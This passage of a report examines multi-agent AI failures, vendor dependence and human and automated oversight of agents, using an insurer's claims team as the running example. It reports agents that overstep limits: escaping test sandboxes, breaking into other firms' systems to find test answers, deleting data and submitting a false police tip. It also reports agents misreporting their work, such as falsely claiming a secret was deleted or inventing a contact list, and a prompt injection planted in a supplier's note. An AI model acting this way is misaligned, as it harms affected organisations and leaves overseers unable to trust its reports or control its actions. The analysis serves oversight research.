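| Two agents kept a conversation going for at least nine days | 1 | Yes |
| One agent taught another to download research papers | 1 | Yes, and the outcome was useful |

Most of the damage therefore required only one agent with too much access and no reliable way to tell who was entitled to give it orders. In the planted-rules case, the agent tried to shut down other agents and removed people from a chat. It also sent the rules to a second agent without being asked, which gave the outsider a possible way to control that agent too.

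The nine-day conversation began when a researcher asked two agents to keep replying to each other. It cost little, using about 60,000 tokens, slightly more than 12 attempts at a benchmark task used in Kim and colleagues' experiments. The more serious problem was that the agents had no rule for stopping, and one had set up a scheduled task to check for new messages indefinitely. During an earlier apparent loop, the owner panicked and shut down one of the agents, then learned that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

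Contact between agents also helped at times. After two agents received similar requests from the same researcher, one warned the other that the requests looked like manipulation, and they agreed on a more cautious policy. In another case, someone claimed that an impostor had taken over the accounts of the agents' owner. Both agents correctly rejected the claim, but they would have rejected it even if it had been true. They checked it by asking the account that was supposedly compromised, and each treated the other's agreement as further support.

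Agents sometimes gave false reports of their own work. One agent reported that it had deleted a secret, but the email containing the secret was still in the mailbox. Another agent or an investigator who relied on that report would be wrong about the state of the system.

Shapira and colleagues set out to show that these failures can happen and did not estimate how often they do. The agents had unusually broad permissions, and the researchers were trying to break them. The paper describes five attempts that failed, including one in which an agent refused more than 14 variations of a manipulative request, but it does not record every failed attempt. People started most of the agents' actions, so the agents were less autonomous than the trial's setting suggests.

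### The contact list that never existed

The AI Village provides a rare public record of a false belief spreading among agents with no attacker involved. The project's four agents spent four days looking for a list of 93 contacts that o3 had invented, even though people kept correcting them. Accounts by the project's organisers explain why.

Each agent in the project keeps written memories and rereads them when it resumes work. AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes o3 as inventing more than the other agents, who tended to accept its statements and write them into their own memories. Several agents had stored the list as a fact by the time visitors in the chat explained that it had never existed. According to AI Digest, the project's organisers also told the agents that one of them had probably made up the memory and the others had recorded it. At one point, o3 reported digital fingerprints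 for files that weren't there, which gave the invented list apparent technical support.

The agents then tried to rebuild the list. Claude Opus 4 searched its mailbox and produced a list of the agents and the project's help desk. Another agent added three venues it had contacted. The resulting files seemed to confirm that a list had once existed.

Useful information did not spread as easily. Gemini created illustrations for the event and emailed one to the other agents, who ignored it. The agents therefore kept an invented list in their shared knowledge but lost a real picture, which suggests that accuracy did not determine what spread. AI Digest's staff say they are still exploring what makes information spread.

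Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* describes how mistakes likely persist from one agent to the next. During a session, an agent can often catch a mistake by checking its conclusion against the log of what it did. After several rounds of summaries, the next agent receives the conclusion without the evidence. This gives insurers a reason to link each important statement in a claim file to the original document.

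The episode did little harm. The agents gave up on the list, and 23 people attended the event, well short of the 100 they had hoped for. The models date from the first half of 2025, and newer ones may be better at accepting corrections, but later agents in the project still invented things. AI Village's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes another episode, in which four Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks. Most of the emails contained errors or inventions. The agents had also invented most of the addresses, which limited how many people received the emails.

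### Incidents with one agent

Incidents can usefully be classified by whether one agent could have produced the same failure alone. By this test, the best-known deletions of data are single-agent incidents. In July 2025, a coding agent from Replit deleted a customer's live database during a freeze on code changes. In February 2026, a personal agent built with OpenClaw, the software used in the *Agents of Chaos* trial, began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, an AI safety researcher at Meta. Yue had told it to ask before acting, but the agent lost that instruction when its software shortened a long history. In both cases, one agent had permission to do something destructive and no separate control stopped it.

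A different group of incidents came to light in the summer of 2026, mostly from tests by AI developers. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) summarises them:

- On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find the answers to a test.
- Nine days later, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems. One had gone undetected for months.
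- On 5 August, Meta said that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company's systems during a security test.
- On the same day, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had created false online identities to persuade a developer to approve malicious code.
- A few days later, researchers found that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had left its test environment to look up answers.

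None of these failures requires one agent to accept another's error. OpenAI's case is the hardest to classify, because two models took part. It would count as a multi-agent failure if one model's messages or actions had influenced the other, but as two single-agent failures with a similar cause if the models had broken the same boundary separately.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported further failures that can occur with only one agent. During evaluations and internal use, Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. In one case, a Claude model submitted a false tip to a police website about unsolved murders.

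Incident reports also describe failures of single agents as cascades. One engineer quoted by TechTarget warns that an agent can make a wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it. A company would handle that by limiting the actions an agent can take in a row, but a cascade between agents also requires checks where one agent hands work to another.

These incidents matter to anyone who runs a team of agents, because any agent in the team could fail in the same way and the others might then rely on the result. But none of the incidents is a confirmed cascade between agents in a company's ordinary operations. The contact list is the clearest natural cascade described here, and it happened in a public experiment.

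### Failures that never become public

The absence of confirmed cascades from these reports is only weak reassurance. Before the public hears about one, a company has to notice the failure, trace it to the interaction between agents and decide to publish. Suppose that 200 cascades happen in a year. If companies notice half of them, trace a fifth of those to the interaction and publish one in twenty of the rest, the public hears of one:

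200 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1

Hypothetically, if companies reported one in 200 cascading failures, 2,000 such failures would produce only 10 reports. Readers therefore cannot estimate the number of failures from the number of reports unless they also know how likely a failure is to be reported.

Multi-agent failures may be especially likely to go unnoticed. In the compensation simulation, the customer received an answer and each payment looked normal, so nobody had a reason to complain. A customer who receives too much money may not mention it, and one whose claim waits for weeks may assume that all claims take that long. A company that notices a loss may blame the last agent in the chain or keep quiet to protect its reputation.

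Reports can also make agents seem more dangerous than they are. An AI system that breaks into another company attracts far more attention than thousands of claims processed correctly. The summer's incidents came largely from developers deliberately testing powerful models, and *Agents of Chaos* selected its cases to show vulnerabilities. A list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate without a count of all the tasks agents attempted. A rise in reports could come from more failures, more agents in use or companies being more willing to disclose them.

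An organisation can learn more from its own records than from public incidents. If the insurer compared 3,000 randomly chosen claims with their original documents and found no cascade, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 1,000 (three divided by the number of claims checked). At 100,000 claims a year, that could still mean up to 100 cascades, and the estimate would cover only failures that reviewers could recognise from the documents.

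## The record of dependence on AI vendors

An agent team can stop working, or start working differently, without any agent making a mistake. Outside companies usually supply the model, the computers it runs on and the connections to other systems. In 2025 and 2026, businesses and government agencies lost access to models through outages, retirements and political disputes, and attackers stole customer data through a shared connection. Most of these problems are familiar from cloud computing. A less familiar problem is that a supplier can change how an agent behaves while every connection keeps working.

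### Five layers beneath a claims team

Reid and colleagues describe an agent as a model with two kinds of software around it. The harness runs the agent's loop, and the scaffold gives the model tools, memory and other services. A company can write this software itself, build on a ready-made framework or buy finished agents. The table shows what the insurer in the earlier example might depend on.

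| Layer | What it supplies | What the insurer loses if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model behind each agent | All reading, assessing and checking |
| Cloud | Computers and storage | The agents, the claim files or both |
| Agent framework | Software that runs the loop and manages handoffs | Movement of claims from one agent to the next |
| Connectors | Links to email, policy records and the bank | Current information, or control over who can read it |
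| Finished agents | A complete agent, such as a fraud checker | One job, and sight of the layers underneath it |

Suppose the insurer builds its own intake, assessment and payment agents, buys the fraud-check agent from a specialist, and keeps another supplier's claims agent in reserve. It has contracts with three companies, but the specialist and the reserve supplier both use the same model vendor as the insurer. An outage at that vendor would stop the insurer's own agents, the fraud-check agent and the reserve agent at the same time. Staff who take over may also lose the claim summaries they rely on, because an agent writes them.

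A layer shared by the main system and its fallback can greatly increase the time that both are down. Suppose each is unavailable 0.5% of the time, or about 44 hours a year. If their outages are independent, both are down at the same time for about 13 minutes a year. If a fifth of each system's downtime comes from the shared layer, that rises to about nine hours. The same arithmetic applies to agents whose errors have a common cause.

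Often no single company can see the whole arrangement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a finished business agent as a joint product whose supplier cannot foresee every use and whose customer cannot inspect the model. Buying agents also removes the need for in-house expertise, as Reid and colleagues point out, so the customer may have nobody able to ask what the agent is built on.

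### Changes that produce no error message

When a supplier replaces the model inside an agent, the agent's judgements change, but requests still succeed and answers still arrive in the right format. This makes the change harder to notice than a cloud service failure, which causes requests to fail.

NinjaCat's *Feb 17-18th Agent Model Option Cleanup* (2026) records how the company, whose software lets customers build agents, removed older models from its menu and automatically moved every agent that used them. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 moved to Opus 4.6, nine months before Anthropic announced that it would retire the older model. Agents on other discontinued Anthropic models moved to Sonnet 4.6, which NinjaCat had added that same day, so their owners could not have tested it on NinjaCat beforehand. The new models may well have been better on average, but a customer's process could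 still have depended on how the old model behaved.

Suppose the old model flagged suspicious invoices in 4% of the insurer's claims and the new one flags 2%. At 100,000 claims a year, investigators receive 2,000 fewer cases. The new model may be raising fewer false alarms or missing forgeries, and the insurer's monitoring software will report a healthy system either way. Rerunning 1,000 old claims through the new model would probably reveal the change, with about 20 flags instead of 40. A sample of 100 would be too small, because a fall from four flags to two could easily be chance.

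Conventional software can also change without warning, but its developers can usually specify what it should do and test the result against that specification. There is no such specification for how suspicious an AI system should be of a vaguely worded letter.

A vendor's safety rules also affect what an agent does. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts until Anthropic and its partners adjusted the arrangement. A person sees a refusal at once, but the next agent in a chain might treat a refused fraud check as one that found nothing.

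### Outages of a major model service

On 24 August 2026, a worldwide outage hit Anthropic's chatbot, coding tool, workplace agent and the programming interface (API) that other companies' software uses. Kanchwala's *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* describes raised error rates across multiple models, so switching from one Claude model to another might not have helped. Users in the United States filed more than 1,300 reports on the complaint site Downdetector. That figure doesn't measure how much business stopped, partly because automated systems, such as those that process claims, don't file reports.

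Five weeks later, on 29 September, several Claude services failed again in what Anthropic called a partial outage, according to Schoon (2026), in *It's not just you, Claude is down in confirmed partial outage [U]*.

Customers can also lose access while the model itself is working. On 2 December, Anthropic was slow to credit payments to customers' accounts, and some customers stayed blocked after they had paid. IsAIDownNow's *Claude problems on 2 December 2026* (2026) reports that the incident lasted 1 hour 14 minutes. An insurer that buys credit in advance could run out in the middle of a storm, when its agents use the most credit, and keeping a larger balance as a precaution costs little.

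### The retirement of Claude Sonnet 3.7

Anthropic announced on 28 October 2025 that it would retire Claude Sonnet 3.7, and did so 114 days later, on 19 February 2026. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic retired eight models between January and November 2026.

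The retirement of Sonnet 3.7 left Kim and colleagues' comparison of agent teams incomplete. They had tested nine models on four benchmarks, but only eight were available for two further benchmarks, on software repair and terminal work. Their study therefore has 260 configurations instead of 270. The loss is small, but nobody can now fill the gap or repeat the original Sonnet 3.7 runs through Anthropic's API.

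Companies face the same problem when they investigate a failure, because rerunning a case with one step corrected requires the model that originally handled it. Anthropic retired the September 2025 version of Sonnet 4.5 at the end of November 2026, 14 months after the date in its name. If a customer disputes a claim two years later, the insurer may be unable to reproduce the decision, even though it can read it in its records.

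A model's retirement date can also differ between the services that offer it. Snowflake's *Cortex model deprecations for April 2026* (2026) said calls to Sonnet 3.7 through its data platform would fail after 28 April, 68 days later than on Anthropic's own service. Anthropic emails customers who use a model through its API, but tells customers of cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. If an insurer's worker agents and the agent that checks them use the same model through different services, either could stop working about two months before the other.

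Vendors withdraw settings as well as models. The API version of 21 October 2026 rejects "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. Operators who raised it to make copies of a model less likely to make the same mistakes now have to give the copies different prompts instead.

### Access lost through disputes with governments

A government can end access to a vendor's models without the notice that vendors give when they schedule retirements. In late 2025 the US Department of War (the Pentagon) asked Anthropic to allow its models to be used "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 the department gave Anthropic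 until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. At 3.47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, also barred defence contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to the military.

The military had six months to phase Claude out. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Lockheed Martin expected little disruption because it did not depend on a single model vendor.

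In August the California court found the measures unlawful. But in September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and the Pentagon could continue removing Claude (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). A contractor waiting for the law to become clear would have waited at least seven months.

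A second dispute affected ordinary customers. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from supplying its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any foreign national. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone late that day. According to the law firm Steptoe, it did so because giving a foreign national access inside the United States also counts as an export, and Anthropic would have needed licences covering all such users. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude Opus 4.8 and other less powerful models were unaffected. The government lifted the controls on Fable on 30 June, and the model returned worldwide the next day, according to ITECS's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*. Mythos returned only for approved US organisations.

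In June, companies could fall back on an older model from the same vendor, but that might not have helped in the August outage. Few companies could have depended on the newest models for long, so the shutdown probably did less damage than a ban on an established model would have.

Vendors also cut off customers deliberately. Under a rule Anthropic introduced in September 2025, a company in Singapore or Germany could lose access if Chinese entities owned more than half of it, as the software firm OmbuLabs notes. Beam AI, which sells agents, lists three AI companies that lost a model provider between June 2025 and August 2026. One was the coding company Cursor, which had sent only 5% of its traffic to the provider it lost. Beam AI recommends that companies calculate their own share. This figure can understate the risk in a chain of agents, because if a company's 5% includes a fraud check that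 every payment needs, losing the provider stops all payments.

### Stolen logins at a shared connector

Connectors create a different risk, because an intruder can use them even when they are working normally. In August 2025, attackers used stolen login tokens from Drift, an AI chat product owned by the sales-software company Salesloft. Organisations using Drift had linked it to their accounts at Salesforce, which stores customer records, and the tokens let the attackers export data from those accounts without breaking into Salesforce. Google's Threat Intelligence Group dated the main thefts to 8–18 August and estimated that they might have affected more than 700 organisations.

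The attackers searched the stolen records for passwords and access keys to other services. The internet company Cloudflare found 104 of its access tokens in the data stolen from its account and replaced them all. A breach at one supplier can therefore give attackers access to systems that the supplier had no connection to. Salesloft and Salesforce stopped the misuse by cancelling Drift's tokens, which also disconnected legitimate customers.

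This did not require one agent to pass an error to another. But a team of agents tends to need more connectors than a single chatbot, and the insurer's agents could use one login that opens every claim file. If a thief obtains that login, having a second model vendor will not protect the files.

### How concentrated the market is

Staufer and colleagues examined 30 widely used general-purpose agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Nearly all relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Most of the exceptions came from Chinese developers with their own models. The researchers warn that this shared dependence creates possible single points of failure, through outages, price changes or weaker safety. However, it also lets evaluators concentrate on a few models.

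Only nine of the 30 agents explicitly let users choose among model providers. HubSpot's business agents, for example, support only OpenAI models and select one automatically. A company that buys two such products may be unable to run them on different vendors' models.

Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Sharing a standard creates less dependence than sharing a supplier, because many companies can run their own connectors and an outage at one doesn't stop the rest. A flaw in widely copied connector software could still affect many companies.

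The index counts products, not customers or spending, so it doesn't measure market share. It also leaves out agents that companies build for their own use and agents for a single profession. Cheaper open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, may be most common in those two groups.

A joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, though much of that use is hard to track. The committees' chairs studied Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes Cursor. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the three companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

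The chairs base their warning that removal could take years and cost billions on a comparison with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress funded a $5 billion programme to replace. Their foreword gives a shorter time for AI models, where replacing the modified copies "can take months of work". Finding those copies may be harder, since a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into another product. An insurer that buys a finished agent might be using such a model without knowing it.

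Downloaded models remove one kind of dependence, because the developer can't switch off a copy that already runs on the customer's computers. But the customer still depends on the developer for the next version. The House report notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### What financial regulators require

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since 17 January 2025, requires banks, most insurers and other financial firms to plan for the failure of outside technology suppliers, whether or not those suppliers sell AI. Firms must keep a register of their information technology contracts, including subcontractors behind important functions. Before signing a contract for such a function, they must consider whether they could easily replace the supplier and whether they already depend on it elsewhere. They also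 need tested exit plans and contracts that provide for a transition period.

DORA also lets European supervisors oversee the most important suppliers directly. In November 2025 they named 19, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. The list did not include OpenAI or Anthropic, so supervisors could examine the cloud providers through which many firms use their models, but not the two companies. Britain has had a similar regime since January 2025.

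The insurer in the example is Australian and is subject to CPS 230, a standard from Australia's prudential regulator that has applied since July 2025. The standard treats claims processing as a critical operation unless an insurer can justify otherwise. The insurer must decide how long an interruption it can tolerate, maintain a plan for staying within that limit and test the plan.

These rules are better suited to outages and supplier failures than to changes in a model's behaviour. A service contract typically guarantees that a system will be available and respond within a certain time. A new model can meet both guarantees while approving claims that the old one would have flagged. DORA requires exit plans to consider a decline in quality, but the firm has to detect it first. An insurer could also require its agent suppliers to announce every change of model in advance and keep the old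 model available while it tests the new one.

### The cost and limits of fallbacks

The usual remedies protect against different failures, and most offer little against a stolen connector login.

| Remedy | Outage | Retired or altered model | Lost access | Stolen connector login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model vendor | Helps if the two share no other layer | Helps after testing | Helps | No help |
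| Self-hosted model | Replaces the vendor's outages with the company's own | Helps | Helps for versions already downloaded | No help |
| Pinned model version | No help | Delays the change | No help | No help |
| Exit plan | Too slow for short outages | Helps | Helps | Helps if it covers connectors |
| Manual work | Helps if enough staff remain | Helps during testing | Helps | Helps once the connector is off |

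If the insurer adds a second vendor, it has to adapt its prompts to another model and repeat its tests whenever either vendor replaces a model. It also has to decide whether to switch every agent or only those that failed. A partial switch can create a mixed team that nobody has tested, and mixing models can change how well a team performs. Kim and colleagues tested 13 mixed-model teams on web research. Mixed teams with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than teams made up only of the stronger model, while mixed teams of peers did 2 points better. The second vendor's model may also repeat many of the first one's mistakes, so adding it does more to keep the insurer's service running than to prevent errors.

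Two vendors can also fail at the same time. On 18 November 2025, a fault at Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, cut off many users of both ChatGPT and Claude for several hours. To find such shared dependencies, the insurer has to block access to its main vendor and see whether the fallback works.

Running an open-weight model on its own computers gives the insurer the most control over versions, but a fallback has to be ready before an emergency. If suitable servers cost A$30 an hour, keeping them running all year costs about A$263,000, or about A$6,000 per hour of use if the main vendor is down for 44 hours that year. Renting servers only when needed is cheaper, but other companies may want them at the same time. Running its own model also makes the insurer responsible for security updates and repairs.

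Pinning means requesting a dated version of a model, which doesn't change until the vendor retires it. It takes almost no effort and gives the insurer time to test a replacement. Anthropic guarantees at least 60 days between announcing a model's retirement and removing it from its API. Pinning may be impossible for an agent that the insurer buys ready-made, as NinjaCat's customers found.

The June shutdown gave customers no notice, whereas exit plans often assume an orderly departure. Afterwards, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised companies to identify every direct and indirect use of the most advanced models, and to record when access stopped and which model took over. It also advised checking whether a provider might keep sending requests to a suspended model. An insurer that makes this inventory in advance can also use it to find hidden dependence on one vendor. An exit plan is much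 more useful if it names a replacement that the insurer has already tested on past claims.

Manual work is the only fallback that needs no model, but the people who could do it may have lost their jobs to automation. Suppose a storm brings 3,000 insurance claims and each takes a person 45 minutes. A department of 150 assessors could finish in two days, while the 20 who remain after automation would need 15 days.

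Those who remain may also be out of practice. The best evidence comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies performed without AI at four Polish clinics before and after the clinics introduced AI assistance. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Other changes at the clinics could explain part of the fall, and performing colonoscopies is a different skill from assessing claims.

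An insurer can keep its staff in practice by giving them a random 2% of claims to handle without agents. At 100,000 claims a year, this takes about 1,500 hours, or roughly one full-time job. A team of 20 would each handle about two of these claims a week. The insurer can also run its agents on the same claims and compare the results, which would help it notice when a model's judgements have changed.

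## Studies of human approval, automated checks and permissions

An insurer with enough trained staff can require a person to approve its agents' actions. It can also limit what each agent can do, check the agents' actions with software, and prepare to stop the agents and undo their work. Most experiments so far concern human approval and automated review. There is much less evidence on how to stop a team of agents safely or reverse what it has done.

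### Reviewer time

Under human approval, an agent pauses before an action until a person accepts or rejects it. The number of reviewers this takes is

reviewers = decisions per hour × minutes per review / 60

If the insurer handles 50 claims an hour and each of its four agents requests one approval per claim, reviewers must make 200 decisions an hour. Two people can keep up if each decision takes 36 seconds and they never pause, but the insurer needs 36 people if each decision takes 10.8 minutes.

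Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, showed people the full evidence about a proposed action and measured a median of 33 to 39 seconds per decision, depending on the layout. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found that programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught an agent's hidden mistake. That average includes time spent instructing the agent and repairing the code, so approval alone would take less.

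At the slower pace, two reviewers can examine 11 of the 200 decisions that arrive each hour. The other 189 have to wait, or the reviewers approve them without examining them. This problem, called oversight saturation, can go unnoticed for months because every action still has a person's approval. After a storm, 3,000 claims would produce 12,000 requests, and even at 36 seconds each, two people would need 60 hours to review them.

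Software teams have the same difficulty. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes how reviewing every command becomes the bottleneck once agents work for hours or several run in parallel. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load per reviewer and tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on each. When the load exceeds the limit, the system should slow down, pause less important agents or bring in more reviewers. This protects the quality of review but gives up some of the speed that made agents attractive.

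### Mistakes that reviewers approve

An approval request usually shows only the next action, which can look harmless even when it completes something the user has forbidden. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals from some invoices. Malicious text in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a report, and the agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is allowed and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

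Hossain and colleagues had 80 volunteers judge 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four displays.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
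| The same facts, arranged to show the action's overall effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more evidence. Arranging the evidence better brought a further gain, but this could be due to chance, and it disappeared when the violation depended on a link across several steps. In those cases, reviewers approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with each of the fuller displays. Reviewers in ordinary work might do worse than these volunteers, because they would see far fewer unsafe requests and have less reason to be suspicious, but they might also take more care over their own company's money.

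Dissanayake and colleagues tested whether people notice faults that nothing draws attention to. They gave 36 programmers a coding agent whose work sometimes contained a mistake that passed the visible checks. The programmers fixed 28 of the 71 mistakes. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the result four or five out of five, so asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the problem. Programming skill was associated with better results, but experience with AI agents was not.

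A visible failure made programmers more careful, but only briefly. When a hidden mistake came immediately after one that the checks had exposed, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated output and discount contrary information. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. An approval screen would create the same obstacle if approving took one click and rejecting required filling in a form.

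A better interface doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an agent's assumptions helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not make their final judgements meaningfully more accurate. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that the problem grows over time because people who rely on agents lose the skills they need to supervise them.

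### Approval in everyday use

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding tool, accepted 93% of approval requests. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many users click through by habit.

A high approval rate does not by itself show that reviewers are inattentive. If 99% of requests were safe, a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of them. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, which suggests they pay more attention to plans than to routine commands. But people can also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, whereas they would seldom have a preference about a routine command.

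A test with planted commands gives stronger evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command, which could not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, and the refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than an ordinary user, and Anthropic had an interest in showing that its automated alternative was better. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

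According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that users would stop a dangerous action in time, because the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

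People are also less involved where the work is harder to check. For other companies' agents running on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex tasks. Claude made these classifications, and some companies may review the work later in ways Anthropic cannot see.

Reviewing plans may be a better use of people's attention than reviewing each step. Reid and colleagues cite a study of a team with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which a flawed first plan was the strongest predictor of failure and later agents corrected few earlier errors. But a good plan does not guarantee good actions, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that developers tend to treat a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it will do.

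### Triage, sampling and seeded errors

Reid and colleagues recommend triage, in which automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions and people review those that are unusual, irreversible or costly. If the insurer sends a reviewer one decision from each of the riskiest 10% of its claims, the reviewer gets five decisions an hour. At 10.8 minutes each, these take 54 minutes, so one reviewer would be enough, compared with 36 without triage.

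The risk rules can be wrong. A rule that flags large payments would catch the A$2,400 invoice that the intake agent recorded as A$24,000, but it would miss the error if the agent recorded A$240 instead. The single reviewer would also have only six minutes to spare each hour, which leaves almost no capacity for the extra claims after a storm.

Sampling gives the insurer some information about claims that nobody would otherwise review. Of 100,000 claims a year, triage leaves 90,000 to automated rules, and a random 2% sample contains 1,800 of them. If 1% of these claims are wrong, the sample contains about 18 of the 900 errors. Sampling therefore prevents few individual errors, but it can reveal a problem with a whole class of claims.

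Reviewers miss errors in the sample too, and seeded errors measure how many. The insurer inserts cases with known mistakes into the queue, makes sure that none can lead to a real payment, and counts how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 40%, they will find only about 7 of the 18 real errors. The corrected estimate is

error rate = errors found / (claims checked × catch rate) = 7 / (1,800 × 0.4) ≈ 1%

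Without the correction, the insurer would estimate an error rate of 0.4%. The corrected figure is still uncertain because it is based on seven errors, and it will be too low if the seeded mistakes are easier to spot than real ones. Reid and colleagues also suggest having experts examine past cases with plenty of time. The insurer can then compare their findings with what reviewers catch at normal speed. The difference shows how much the workload reduces reviewers' accuracy.

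### Structured handoffs

The fixed fields of a structured handoff can make an agent ask for missing information instead of guessing. Reid and colleagues give the example of a contractor who asks a company chatbot for a flight to a conference in Sydney. If the chatbot passes the request on as a sentence, the booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive based at head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. If the chatbot has to fill in a form, the fields for departure airport and cabin class are empty, so the booking agent stops and asks.

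The form also gives the company a fixed place to attach logs and automatic checks. Reid and colleagues consider structured handoffs one of the most valuable technical controls. Their evidence is an analysis of failed runs and the experience of engineers at GitHub, which is weaker than a comparison of the same team with and without forms.

A form can only carry information that its designers thought to include. A standard login form, for example, might have had no field for the username rule that the Berkeley team's phone agent failed to pass on. An agent may also fill a required field with a guess, so the form should allow "unknown" as an answer. Reid and colleagues recommend logging both each message and what each agent inferred from it, which would later show where a guess entered the system.

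Wang and colleagues treat valid format, permission and reversibility as independent guarantees. A payment request can be correctly formatted even though nobody authorised it, and an authorised payment can still be impossible to reverse.

### Automated review

In automated review, software rather than a person judges each action. In Anthropic's version for Claude Code, harmless actions such as reading a file go ahead at once. A fast filter examines riskier actions and errs on the side of blocking them. If it flags an action, a model reviews that action again with longer reasoning. This reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot sway its decision.

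Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by its staff's agents, and the system wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, the system would, at these rates, stop about eight, miss two and block 40 harmless ones. The false alarms do little harm, because the agent usually finds another way to do the task.

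In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic advises against replacing careful human review with the system for high-stakes infrastructure.

Most human review is less careful than that. 13.6% of testers refused the planted commands, while the automated system blocked 89% of them. People refused only six of the 116 commands it let through, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to just 89.6%. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is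 weaker because users chose their own setting, possibly according to the task.

The programmer Willison (2026) accepts that automated review is better than constant approval requests. But he notes that 11% of the dangerous commands still got through, and he asks for more independent confirmation. An attacker could, for instance, hide a harmful program in a seemingly routine step for running a project's tests. Willison prefers to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

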